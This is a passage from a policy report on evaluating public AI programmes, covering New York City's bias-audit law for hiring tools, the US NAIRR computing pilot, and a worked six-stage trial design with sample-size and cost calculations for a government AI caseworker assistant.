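New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a good test of how much a safeguard on paper can achieve. Employers that use certain automated tools to make hiring or promotion decisions must pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first of its kind in the world.

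The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful effect on that group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

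#### How many employers complied

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports (5 per cent) and 12 notices to candidates (4 per cent). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, wider search that found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 list of America's largest companies, while more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to handle job applications.

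The share of employers breaking the law is probably much lower than these figures suggest, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it. Not all application software uses AI. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it entirely, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human judgement. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance" because a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law or that it had no duty to publish one.

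Employers may also hide bad results. In the early search, nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, and the researchers suspected that lawyers were advising companies that publishing evidence of bias was riskier than publishing nothing. But 53 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues later collected had at least one ratio below 0.8, so at least some employers were willing to publish unflattering figures.

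#### What the audits can show

The published ratios are less informative than they look because they leave out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. There were such applicants in 83 per cent of the audits. Suppose another 40 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 45 of 140 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.64. If it selected all 40 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.21.

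Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it requires every missing applicant to belong to the same group. If the missing applicants were split between groups in the same proportions as the rest, the figure would be 28 per cent, which is still high enough to cast doubt on a reassuring audit.

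Other weaknesses come from the law itself. An employer may use an audit based on other companies' applicants, even if its own pass mark differs from theirs. An auditor who lacks enough real data may use test data, and some test data consisted of randomly generated scores. Random scores favour no group, so an audit based on them provides no information about the tool.

#### Enforcement and its effects

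The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that it had received no new resources to enforce the law when it passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Gerchick and colleagues, writing at about the same time, knew of no enforcement action.

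State auditors then examined the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. They also rechecked 32 companies' bias audits that the department had reviewed, and found at least 17 possible problems where the department had found one. The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

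The law probably led a few dozen organisations to publish audits they would otherwise have kept private or never commissioned. Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools, because recruiters who screen applications themselves can be biased too.

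The law applied to the whole city from the start, without a pilot. It was still in force in late 2026, and enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that automated decisions are among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

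### Computing power for American researchers

Advanced AI research can require more computing power than a university laboratory can afford. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models from federal agencies and companies. One of the pilot's aims is to improve the security of AI and the understanding of how it works.

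*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. One NSF announcement gives a total of "over 800" research projects, and another gives more than 600. The totals may differ because they date from different months and count different things, so they should not be used to measure growth.

The capacity of a pilot's machines can also overstate how much computing its users receive. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an early estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the combined capacity of the pilot's machines at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia AI chip. But the pilot's users shared those machines with other projects. They received about 3.3 million hours on single chips or on nodes, which can contain several chips. If every hour had been on a single chip,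 the total would equal running all 29,000 of the machines' graphics chips for less than five days. The true figure is higher because some hours were on nodes, but it was probably still a small part of a year's capacity.

NSF concluded that the pilot had shown both "the demand for and the impact of" a national resource. The number of users is decent evidence of demand but poor evidence of impact, because some teams might have found computers elsewhere or done equally useful work with fewer. NSF could learn more by comparing applicants who narrowly qualified for computing time with those who narrowly missed out. If both groups later published similar work, the programme would have made little difference to researchers near the cut-off, though it might still have helped the strongest applicants.

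The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but NSF kept it going. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The award pays for coordination, training and a central website for users, while partners provide much of the computing. Congress has not given the programme a permanent legal basis, although senators have reintroduced a bill to do so, according to MeriTalk. NAIRR is the clearest example here of a pilot becoming a regular service, and the published case for expanding it rests mostly on outputs.

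### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

Safety programmes are harder to evaluate than a tool that helps officials answer letters, which produces thousands of results a week that an evaluator can check. A safety programme succeeds when something harmful doesn't happen, and the harm may have been unlikely even without the programme.

Suppose faulty updates to medical AI seriously harm one patient in 10,000, and a new rule would halve that rate. A trial would need about 470,000 patients with the rule and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the harm affected one patient in 100, about 4,700 in each group would be enough. Small programmes therefore cannot measure rare harms directly. Even if none of the Airlock's seven products ever hurt anyone, that would be statistically consistent with up to a third of such products being dangerous.

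Discrimination in hiring is probably much more common, but the people it affects rarely see it. A rejected applicant may not know that the employer used a tool, and can't see how it scored everyone else. In the same testimony, Mayuga said the department had not received a significant number of complaints. If real callers fared like the state auditors, only 25 of every 100 complaints to the helpline would have reached the department. Repairing the helpline could quadruple the number of complaints the department receives, even if employers treated applicants no differently.

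Self-selection is a problem here too, because the developers that applied to the Airlock may already have been more careful than average. About three quarters of them were very small or small businesses. The agency could have chosen at random among suitable applicants, but it had good reason to pick products that raised different regulatory questions. Seven products would also have been too few for a fair comparison.

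The Airlock is mainly meant to produce better rules, which usually apply to a whole industry at once. An evaluator would therefore have to use contribution analysis or process tracing rather than a comparison group.

Testing a safeguard is often easier than measuring the harm it is meant to prevent. New York's state auditors tested one by making calls whose correct destination they knew and rechecking files that the department had already cleared. If all 17 of the possible problems they found were real, the department had caught about 6 per cent of them. A safeguard that misses so much is unlikely to prevent much harm, so an easy test like this can expose a failing programme. A good result would prove less, because a department could catch every faulty audit without changing whom employers hire.

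For each programme, one further piece of evidence would be especially useful.

| Programme | Level its evidence reaches | Evidence that would take it further |
|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock | Outputs | Manufacturers test or monitor their products differently because of new guidance |
| British transparency records | Outputs | Public bodies change or drop systems after someone questions a record |
| New York's bias-audit law | Changed behaviour at some employers | Less discrimination against matched test applicants |
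| NAIRR | Outputs | Applicants who only just qualified do more or better research than those who only just missed out |

To test New York's law, researchers would send employers pairs of invented applications that are identical except for a name suggesting a different sex or race. They would do this in New York and in a similar city without the law, then repeat it after enforcement improved. If the gap in replies shrank in New York but not in the other city, that would be fairly strong evidence that the law had reduced harm.

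### Early action and false assurance

Some people argue that governments can't wait for this kind of evidence. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report from the office of New York City's elected Public Advocate, says that AI is developing so quickly that "the time to be proactive is now". This argument is strongest for rare but serious harms. If a failure in a widely used medical product would cost £100 million, the Airlock would cover its £1.2 million annual cost by cutting the chance of such a failure by 1.2 percentage points a year. No evaluation could detect so small a change, so a government that insisted on proof would never pay for the scheme, even if its benefits far exceeded its cost.

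Nobody can check the 1.2 points, so the same calculation could justify almost any cheap programme. A government can still ask for evidence on the earlier steps. If the Airlock produces no guidance by 2029, or manufacturers ignore it, there will be little reason to believe that the Airlock has made patients safer.

Critics of unevaluated programmes also worry that a weak safeguard may be worse than none. New York's law did not require companies to prove that their hiring software was free of bias, but some news outlets reported that it did when it took effect, and some sellers of the software encouraged the same impression. One seller wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green.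 An employer that believed such claims might stop having staff check the tool's rejections.

Gerchick and colleagues document the misleading claims, but not how many employers or applicants relied on them. The law also gave its critics evidence. Without the published audits, flawed as they are, outsiders would know even less about these tools. False assurance is therefore a plausible but unproven harm. It is more worrying for a bias audit, which a company can advertise, than for a grant of computing time.

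New York could have acted just as early and learned much more if it had required employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency for publication in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Researchers would not have had to spend hundreds of hours searching company websites, where some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same address. If the city had also required employers to register any hiring tool they considered exempt, and say why, it could have checked a random sample of those claims and estimated within a year how many employers were breaking the law.

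## An evaluation design for a public AI pilot

Several guides explain how to evaluate AI in public services. Most of their advice is sound, but it doesn't cover who will pay for the system after the pilot or what happens if nobody makes a decision. Either omission can stall a pilot. A six-stage design can combine the guides' advice and fill these gaps.

### What governments and researchers recommend

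The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises evaluators to consider a randomised trial first and turn to other methods if a trial isn't feasible. AI is often easier to randomise than other policies because an administrator can switch a tool on for some people and off for others. Evaluators can randomise who gets the tool or when they get it. If everyone already has access, evaluators can randomise who receives training and encouragement to use it.

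If a pilot has few staff, evaluators can randomise days or individual cases instead. In one of the guidance's invented examples, 12 officers check grant applications over 20 working days, and each day half of them use an AI system that flags possible fraud. That makes 120 officer-days with the system and 120 without (the guidance gives 60 each, apparently by mistake). But officers who keep switching may get confused, or work differently from officers who always have the tool.

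Planning an evaluation late limits the methods available, as another invented example shows. The health service lets 300 GP practices volunteer for an AI tool that monitors patients with lung disease, extends it to every practice a year later, and only then brings in evaluators. Because every practice now has the tool, the evaluators can't run a trial and have to build a comparison group from old records.

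HM Treasury revised the Magenta Book in May 2026, but the new material on AI is about evaluators' own use of it, according to the UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026). The new Test and Learn annex, which is more relevant to pilots, has four stages: explore the problem, design solutions with the people affected, test the riskiest assumptions, and evaluate the whole programme before deciding whether to expand it.

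Early tests can be small. One prison tested a longer working week in one workshop for a week. Lunch came too early, and some prisoners struggled to get to medical appointments without missing work, so the team spent three more months on the design. Tests like this find practical problems but are poor at measuring effects. In Sheffield, 27 parents signed up for a children's literacy programme after staff tried new ways of promoting it, compared with two in another area. However, nobody had matched the areas, and the UK government rightly treats the result as no more than early promise.

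*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) sets out four questions to ask in order. Does the model behave as intended? Do people use the product? Does it change what they think, feel or do? Does it improve outcomes such as health or income? The framework advises funders not to demand an impact trial until a tool has done well on the earlier questions. It began at the Agency Fund, which supports non-profits that build AI products, and J-PAL has also published it. The Center for Global Development then brought together 30 experts, and the practices they agreed on became the *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* in April 2026.

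The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI platform that gives pupils feedback on their essays, alongside a randomised evaluation. Pupils who used it wrote more essays and scored higher in national writing tests, and the state then extended it to all its schools.

The economist John List proposes testing programmes from the start under the conditions they would face at scale (*Optimally Generate Policy-Based Evidence Before Scaling*, 2024). A typical first trial compares the best version of a programme with no programme. List's "option C" adds a version that a government could realistically run everywhere (VoxDev, *Ideas getting bigger and better*).

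*Will It Scale?*, an article by List and Omar Al-Ubaydli in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a preschool that List and colleagues opened near Chicago to test a curriculum. They hired the mix of teachers who would normally work in such a district, because thousands of schools could not all have brilliant ones. The article also describes a smart thermostat whose makers were less careful. They expected it to save energy, but most customers undid the energy-saving settings. List and Al-Ubaydli acknowledge that option C costs more, so officials may play safe and fund famous universities.

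### Where the guides differ and what they omit

All these guides recommend planning the evaluation early and measuring real outcomes as well as how the software performs. They differ on when to run the main trial. Test and Learn reserves it for a design that has stopped changing, and its checklist rules out major changes during the evaluation. An AI supplier may update its model every few months, so a department that followed this strictly might never start the trial. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests a cycle instead: check that the product works, measure its impact, improve it through quick tests, and measure the impact again once the product has changed enough. That suits AI better, but somebody has to decide how much change warrants a new measurement.

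The guides cover funding and decisions in less detail. The Test and Learn checklist includes confirmed funding for the duration of the evaluation, but not afterwards. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. It tells audit committees to ask how officials will decide whether to stop, scale or redesign a pilot, but not what should happen if officials never decide. None of the four invented examples in the UK guidance on AI sets a threshold for expansion in advance.

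The four-level framework grew out of work with non-profits, according to the Center for Global Development, so it was not designed around government services, with their appeals and old records. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argues that the framework also needs process evaluation, the study of how people deliver a programme in practice.

### Six stages

A hypothetical benefits department has 500 offices with 20 caseworkers each. It is considering an AI assistant that reads a claim, points out missing documents and drafts a decision for the caseworker to check. All the department's figures are invented.

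| Stage | Question | Evidence needed to continue | If it is missing | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before funding | Who would pay for the assistant, and what result would justify it? | A named budget holder, baseline data and a signed decision rule | Don't fund the pilot | Good results that nobody acts on |
| 2. Technical tests | Is it accurate on the department's own claims? | Drafts at least as accurate as caseworkers' decisions | Fix or reject it | Bad advice reaching real claimants |
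| 3. Small randomised trial | Does it help with a single claim? | Less time per claim and no clear rise in errors | Revise or stop | Trusting users' guesses about time saved |
| 4. Trial under routine conditions | Does it help ordinary offices? | Enough extra claims closed to cover the cost, and no serious rise in errors | Revise once, or stop | Favourable sites and special support |
| 5. Staggered roll-out | Does the benefit last as use spreads? | Similar gains in each new wave | Pause | Benefits that shrink at scale |
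| 6. Monitoring and retests | Is the current version still good enough? | A pass on stored claims, and a new trial after a major change | Keep the old version or switch it off | Relying on a trial of an old model |

### Before funding

The budget holder should be the person who controls the regular budget for benefit offices. Before the pilot starts, they should sign a statement that they will pay for the assistant if it passes. American cities rarely kept using successful messages unless they were part of an existing routine, so a pilot run only by an innovation team starts out at risk of being dropped even if it succeeds. The statement can't bind a future government, but a refusal to sign it is an early warning that the assistant may not be funded after the pilot.

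The department also collects three months of baseline data on claims closed, errors and waiting times before anyone knows which offices will get the assistant. The English hospital programme made such data a condition of funding but did not always receive it, so it is safer to release the money only after the data arrives.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends choosing what to measure by asking the people affected what worries them and turning each worry into something observable. Its example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants to screen job applicants with AI. One worry is that the tool will create extra work for staff, so the operator needs a measure of productivity. In the benefits department, caseworkers might worry about correcting bad drafts, so evaluators would record how long corrections take.

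Finally, evaluators check that the pilot is large enough to answer its main question. Durham, North Carolina, tested gunshot sensors for a year in a three-square-mile area. The median police response time fell by 1.2 minutes, but researchers could not draw conclusions about gun violence, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*. Before the money is spent, a sample-size calculation can show whether a pilot is too small.

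### Technical tests

Published benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, are a poor substitute for a department's own cases. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents and found no benchmark that met all its criteria, which included realistic public-sector tasks and results that covered cost and fairness.

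The department therefore tests the assistant on 600 past claims for which experienced officers have agreed on the right decision. Some of the claims have missing pages or bad handwriting. Generative models can answer the same question differently each time, so the evaluators run every claim more than once. If caseworkers get 8 per cent of decisions wrong and the assistant gets 15 per cent wrong, the department sends the assistant back to the supplier.

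In a sample of 600 claims, an estimated error rate of 8 per cent is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. For a group with only 50 claims, the margin is more than 7 points, which could hide serious bias. The evaluators should therefore sample extra claims from small groups.

### A small randomised trial

Next, 24 caseworkers in three offices use the assistant for four weeks. The computer randomly assigns each claim to be handled with or without the assistant's draft. At 30 claims a week each, the caseworkers handle 2,880 claims, half of them with a draft.

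Suppose a claim takes 75 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 40 minutes. The trial would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a saving of about 4 minutes per claim. So few people are enough for this precision because each caseworker handles claims with and without the drafts, so differences between caseworkers largely cancel out. The trial can't show whether a whole office would close more claims. It may also understate the benefit if caseworkers apply what they learn from the drafts to their other claims.

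Officers who don't know which claims had a draft should check a sample of the decisions. Indirect measures of error are risky, as a grant example in UK government guidance shows. Officers with the AI system reject 10 per cent of about 20,000 applications, while those without it reject 5 per cent of a similar number. The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups, so the guidance concludes that the system did not cause more legitimate applications to be rejected. But if 4 per cent of rejections were overturned in each group, there would be 80 successful appeals with the system and 40 without it, so twice as many people would be known to have been wrongly refused.

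A good result at this stage justifies a larger trial but not a national roll-out, because three offices that get close attention from the project team are the kind of favourable setting List warns about.

### A trial under routine conditions

The department then picks 60 of its 500 offices at random, making sure to include enough offices with paper records. Neither the supplier nor keen managers choose the sites, so the average result needs much less reweighting than it would if they did. The department then randomly selects 30 of the 60 offices to receive the assistant for six months.

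Those offices get the training and help desk that every office would get after scale-up. Evaluators log any extra hours from the supplier's engineers. To find out whether more support is worth buying, the department could give ten of the 30 offices an on-site trainer. With so few offices, though, it could reliably detect only a large difference, of about two claims a week per caseworker.

Randomly assigning individual caseworkers would require a smaller sample, but colleagues share tips and pass claims to one another, so the assistant could also affect the work of those not assigned to use it. Some delays, such as a queue for one manager's approval, also appear only when a whole office uses the assistant.

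#### The smallest effect it can detect

The 1,200 caseworkers in the 60 offices provide less information than 1,200 unconnected people would, because colleagues share a manager and a local population, so their results tend to be similar. Suppose the correlation within offices is 0.05, meaning that differences between offices account for 5 per cent of the variation in how many claims caseworkers close. The calculation is then as follows.

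design effect = 1 + (staff per office − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

effective sample = 1,200 ÷ 1.95 ≈ 615, or about 308 in each group

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/308 + 1/308) ≈ 0.23 standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If caseworkers close 30 claims a week on average, with a standard deviation of 6, then 0.23 standard deviations is about 1.4 claims a week, or just under 5 per cent.

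The next table shows how the result changes with the design and the assumptions.

| Design | Effective sample | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 offices of 20, correlation 0.05 | 615 | 0.23 |
| Same, but correlation 0.01 | 1,008 | 0.18 |
| Same, but correlation 0.10 | 414 | 0.28 |
| 60 offices of 40, correlation 0.05 | 814 | 0.20 |
| 120 offices of 20, correlation 0.05 | 1,231 | 0.16 |
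| 60 offices of 20, with baseline data that predict half the variation | 615 | 0.16 |

Doubling the number of offices helps more than doubling the staff in each one. Good baseline data can help as much as 60 extra offices and cost far less. The department can also use the baseline data to estimate the correlation before it chooses the design.

#### Costs and the decision rule

Suppose the assistant costs £1,350 a year per caseworker: £600 for licences and computing, £450 for training and support, and £300 for checking decisions. If a caseworker costs the department £45,000 a year, the assistant has to raise output by 3 per cent, or 0.9 claims a week, to cover its cost. The trial can detect an effect of about one claim a week, close to this break-even point, if it has good baseline data. Otherwise it could easily miss an effect large enough to pay for the assistant.

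This calculation values each extra closed claim at the department's current cost of closing one, which makes sense only while there is a backlog. It counts closed claims rather than time saved because, as the National Audit Office points out, a few minutes saved on many tasks rarely free up a useful block of time.

The six-month trial would cost £655,000: £405,000 for the assistant in 30 offices, £150,000 to recheck 100 decisions from each of the 60 offices, and £100,000 for analysts. Before the trial starts, the budget holder would sign the rule below.

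| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 0.9 extra claims a week, and the plausible range rules out a 3-point rise in the error rate | Begin the roll-out |
| The plausible range for extra claims is entirely below 0.9, or errors have clearly risen | Stop |
| Any other result | Revise the assistant and repeat the trial once, with a fixed end date |
| Nobody decides within 30 days of the results | Switch the assistant off |

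With good baseline data, the plausible range extends about 0.7 claims either side of the estimate. The department would therefore stop if the estimate is below 0.2 and revise if it is between 0.2 and 0.9. The rule is fairly lenient, because an estimate of 0.9 could come from a true effect of only 0.3, but the department has a second chance to catch such a mistake during the roll-out.

The limit on errors depends on how precisely the trial can measure them. If 8 per cent of decisions are now wrong, the range for a change in the error rate might extend about 2 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the pilot would fail if the estimated rise were more than 1 point. A department that wanted a stricter limit would need to include more offices in the trial.

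GO Lab's *Evaluating government that learns* describes, from its work on a British government programme, how the same change of course can look like learning or drift. Allowing only one revision helps with this problem. The automatic switch-off prevents a stalled pilot from carrying on unnoticed. It could remove a useful tool, but the complaints that followed would probably force a decision.

### The staggered roll-out

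If the assistant passes the trial, the remaining 470 offices receive it in four waves of about 118, one every three months, in random order. Comparing the first wave with the 352 offices still waiting could detect an effect as small as about 0.09 standard deviations, or just over half a claim a week. That is well below the break-even point, and the first wave is a more precise test than the trial before it.

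The roll-out can also expose problems that 30 offices would not cause, such as an overloaded help desk. If the second wave gains much less than the first, the department pauses and finds out why. The comparison ends when the last wave joins, so evaluators need to measure slower outcomes, such as appeals, before then. If those outcomes matter enough, the department could keep a few randomly chosen offices waiting another year.

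### Monitoring and retests

The £300 a year per caseworker for checking pays for rechecking one decision a month, at £25 each. Nationally, that is 120,000 rechecks a year, enough to spot a rise in errors quickly.

The UK government advises evaluating a system again when it changes significantly or moves to a new context, and recording which model was in use. The department's contract therefore requires the supplier to give 60 days' notice of a new model. The department updates the 600 stored claims for any changes in the benefit rules, then runs the new model on them.

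A new version can make new mistakes even if its total score is similar to the old one's, as happened with the Norwegian mammograms. Officers should therefore read every claim that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, because these claims may all come from people with the same disability or type of job.

If the new version passes, a few caseworkers compare it with the old one for several weeks, with a computer randomly choosing which version drafts each claim. A change in the work itself needs a new trial in whole offices. For instance, if the assistant began sending decisions without a caseworker's approval, the earlier trial would provide little evidence about the risk.

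### A safety programme with few participants

A safety programme may have too few participants for a trial like this. Suppose a government pays for a course that teaches developers of medical AI to test their products after each update, and eight firms apply. The programme still needs a budget holder, a baseline and a decision rule. The evaluators can test whether the firms get better at finding faults, since detecting a fall in patient injuries would take far too many products and years.

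The course has room for only four of the eight firms at a time, so officials draw lots to decide which go first. Six months later, before the other four start, an outside laboratory gives all eight firms copies of their own products containing 20 planted faults, and counts how many each firm finds. There are 70 ways to choose four firms from eight, so if the course made no difference, the chance that every trained firm would find more faults than every untrained firm is 1 in 70, or about 1.4 per cent.

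This works only for large, consistent effects. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, so the laboratory should base them on real incidents. A decision rule might be to continue the course if trained firms find at least five more faults on average and the regulator has used the programme's findings in draft guidance by a set date. Process tracing, with predictions recorded in advance, can test the claim about the regulator.

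Some programmes also change their aims. GO Lab, a research group at the University of Oxford, is evaluating the Cabinet Office's Test, Learn and Grow programme, whose local teams work on problems as different as children's services and unemployment. GO Lab keeps its main questions and core survey measures fixed, lets other parts of the evaluation change, and reports every four months. After a year, it doesn't yet know whether the programme's way of working improves outcomes.

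### Speed, cost and fairness

The most common objection to this design is that it takes too long. In the example, planning takes two months, technical tests one, the small trial two, and the larger trial eight, including time to check decisions. The first wave therefore starts after 13 months, ten months later than if the department had launched straight after the technical tests.

The case for delay depends on how likely the assistant is to work. National use would cost £13.5 million a year. If a good assistant raised output by 6 per cent, worth £27 million a year, the gain after costs would be £13.5 million a year, and a ten-month delay would lose about £11 million. If the assistant were useless and the department took two years to notice, it would waste £27 million. On these figures, and assuming the trials give the right answer, the department should wait unless it is already more than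 about 69 per cent sure that the assistant is good. If it would notice a failure within one year, the threshold falls to about 52 per cent.

These figures overstate how much is lost by waiting, because no department can equip 500 offices at once, as the slow start of the chest-scan AI in English hospitals showed. Evaluators can also save time with an adaptive trial, which the UK government describes in its Test and Learn annex. As results arrive, they update the estimated chance that each version works, and drop any version early if it is clearly failing. Adaptive trials work better for quick outcomes, such as time per claim, than for slow ones, such as appeals.

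The two trials cost about £745,000, or 5.5 per cent of one year's national running costs. That is reasonable for this assistant but too expensive for a tool that costs £10 a year per caseworker, or £100,000 a year in total. For a tool that cheap, the department could go straight from technical tests to a staggered roll-out and draw lots for the order, which costs almost nothing.

Some offices have to wait during the roll-out anyway, and a lottery gives each the same chance of going early. Nobody knows before the trial whether the assistant helps, and the offices without it are spared its mistakes. The objection that waiting is unfair is stronger when good evidence already shows that the assistant helps and waiting could do serious harm. Evaluators could then give every office the assistant and randomise only the extra training. The UK government advises evaluators to consult an ethics committee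 in any case.

**Ministers' timetables** are harder to deal with. A minister who wants good news before an election can announce the trial and the decision date without promising a national roll-out. If the minister has already promised one, officials can still randomise the order in which areas get the system, as Andhra Pradesh did with its new payment system. They would probably be unable to cancel the roll-out, but would still learn how well the system works. A minister could still ignore a published decision rule, but doing so would be more embarrassing than ignoring an unpublished one.

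### Which parts have been tested

Governments have successfully randomised offices, schools and whole districts, as well as the order in which places join a programme. Norwegian researchers have shown that a new model can be checked on stored cases. The sample-size formula is standard, but the correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. According to the Center for Global Development, some organisations have tried the four-level playbook, including Digital Green with its farming chatbot. This shows that teams can use the playbook, but not that it improves their decisions. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* notes that completed studies of AI in the social sector are still scarce.

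The recommendations to name a budget holder, sign a decision rule and set an automatic switch-off are inferences from how other pilots failed. Naming a budget holder may help less than hoped, because the American city trials gave only limited evidence that senior backing leads to adoption. Nobody has tested the six stages as a whole.

A government that funds many pilots could test these three requirements cheaply by imposing them on 30 of 60 new pilots, chosen at random. It would count how many pilots in each group led to a decision to expand, revise or stop within six months of ending, treating an automatic switch-off as no decision. If 40 per cent of the ordinary pilots led to a decision, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 75 per cent among those with the requirements.
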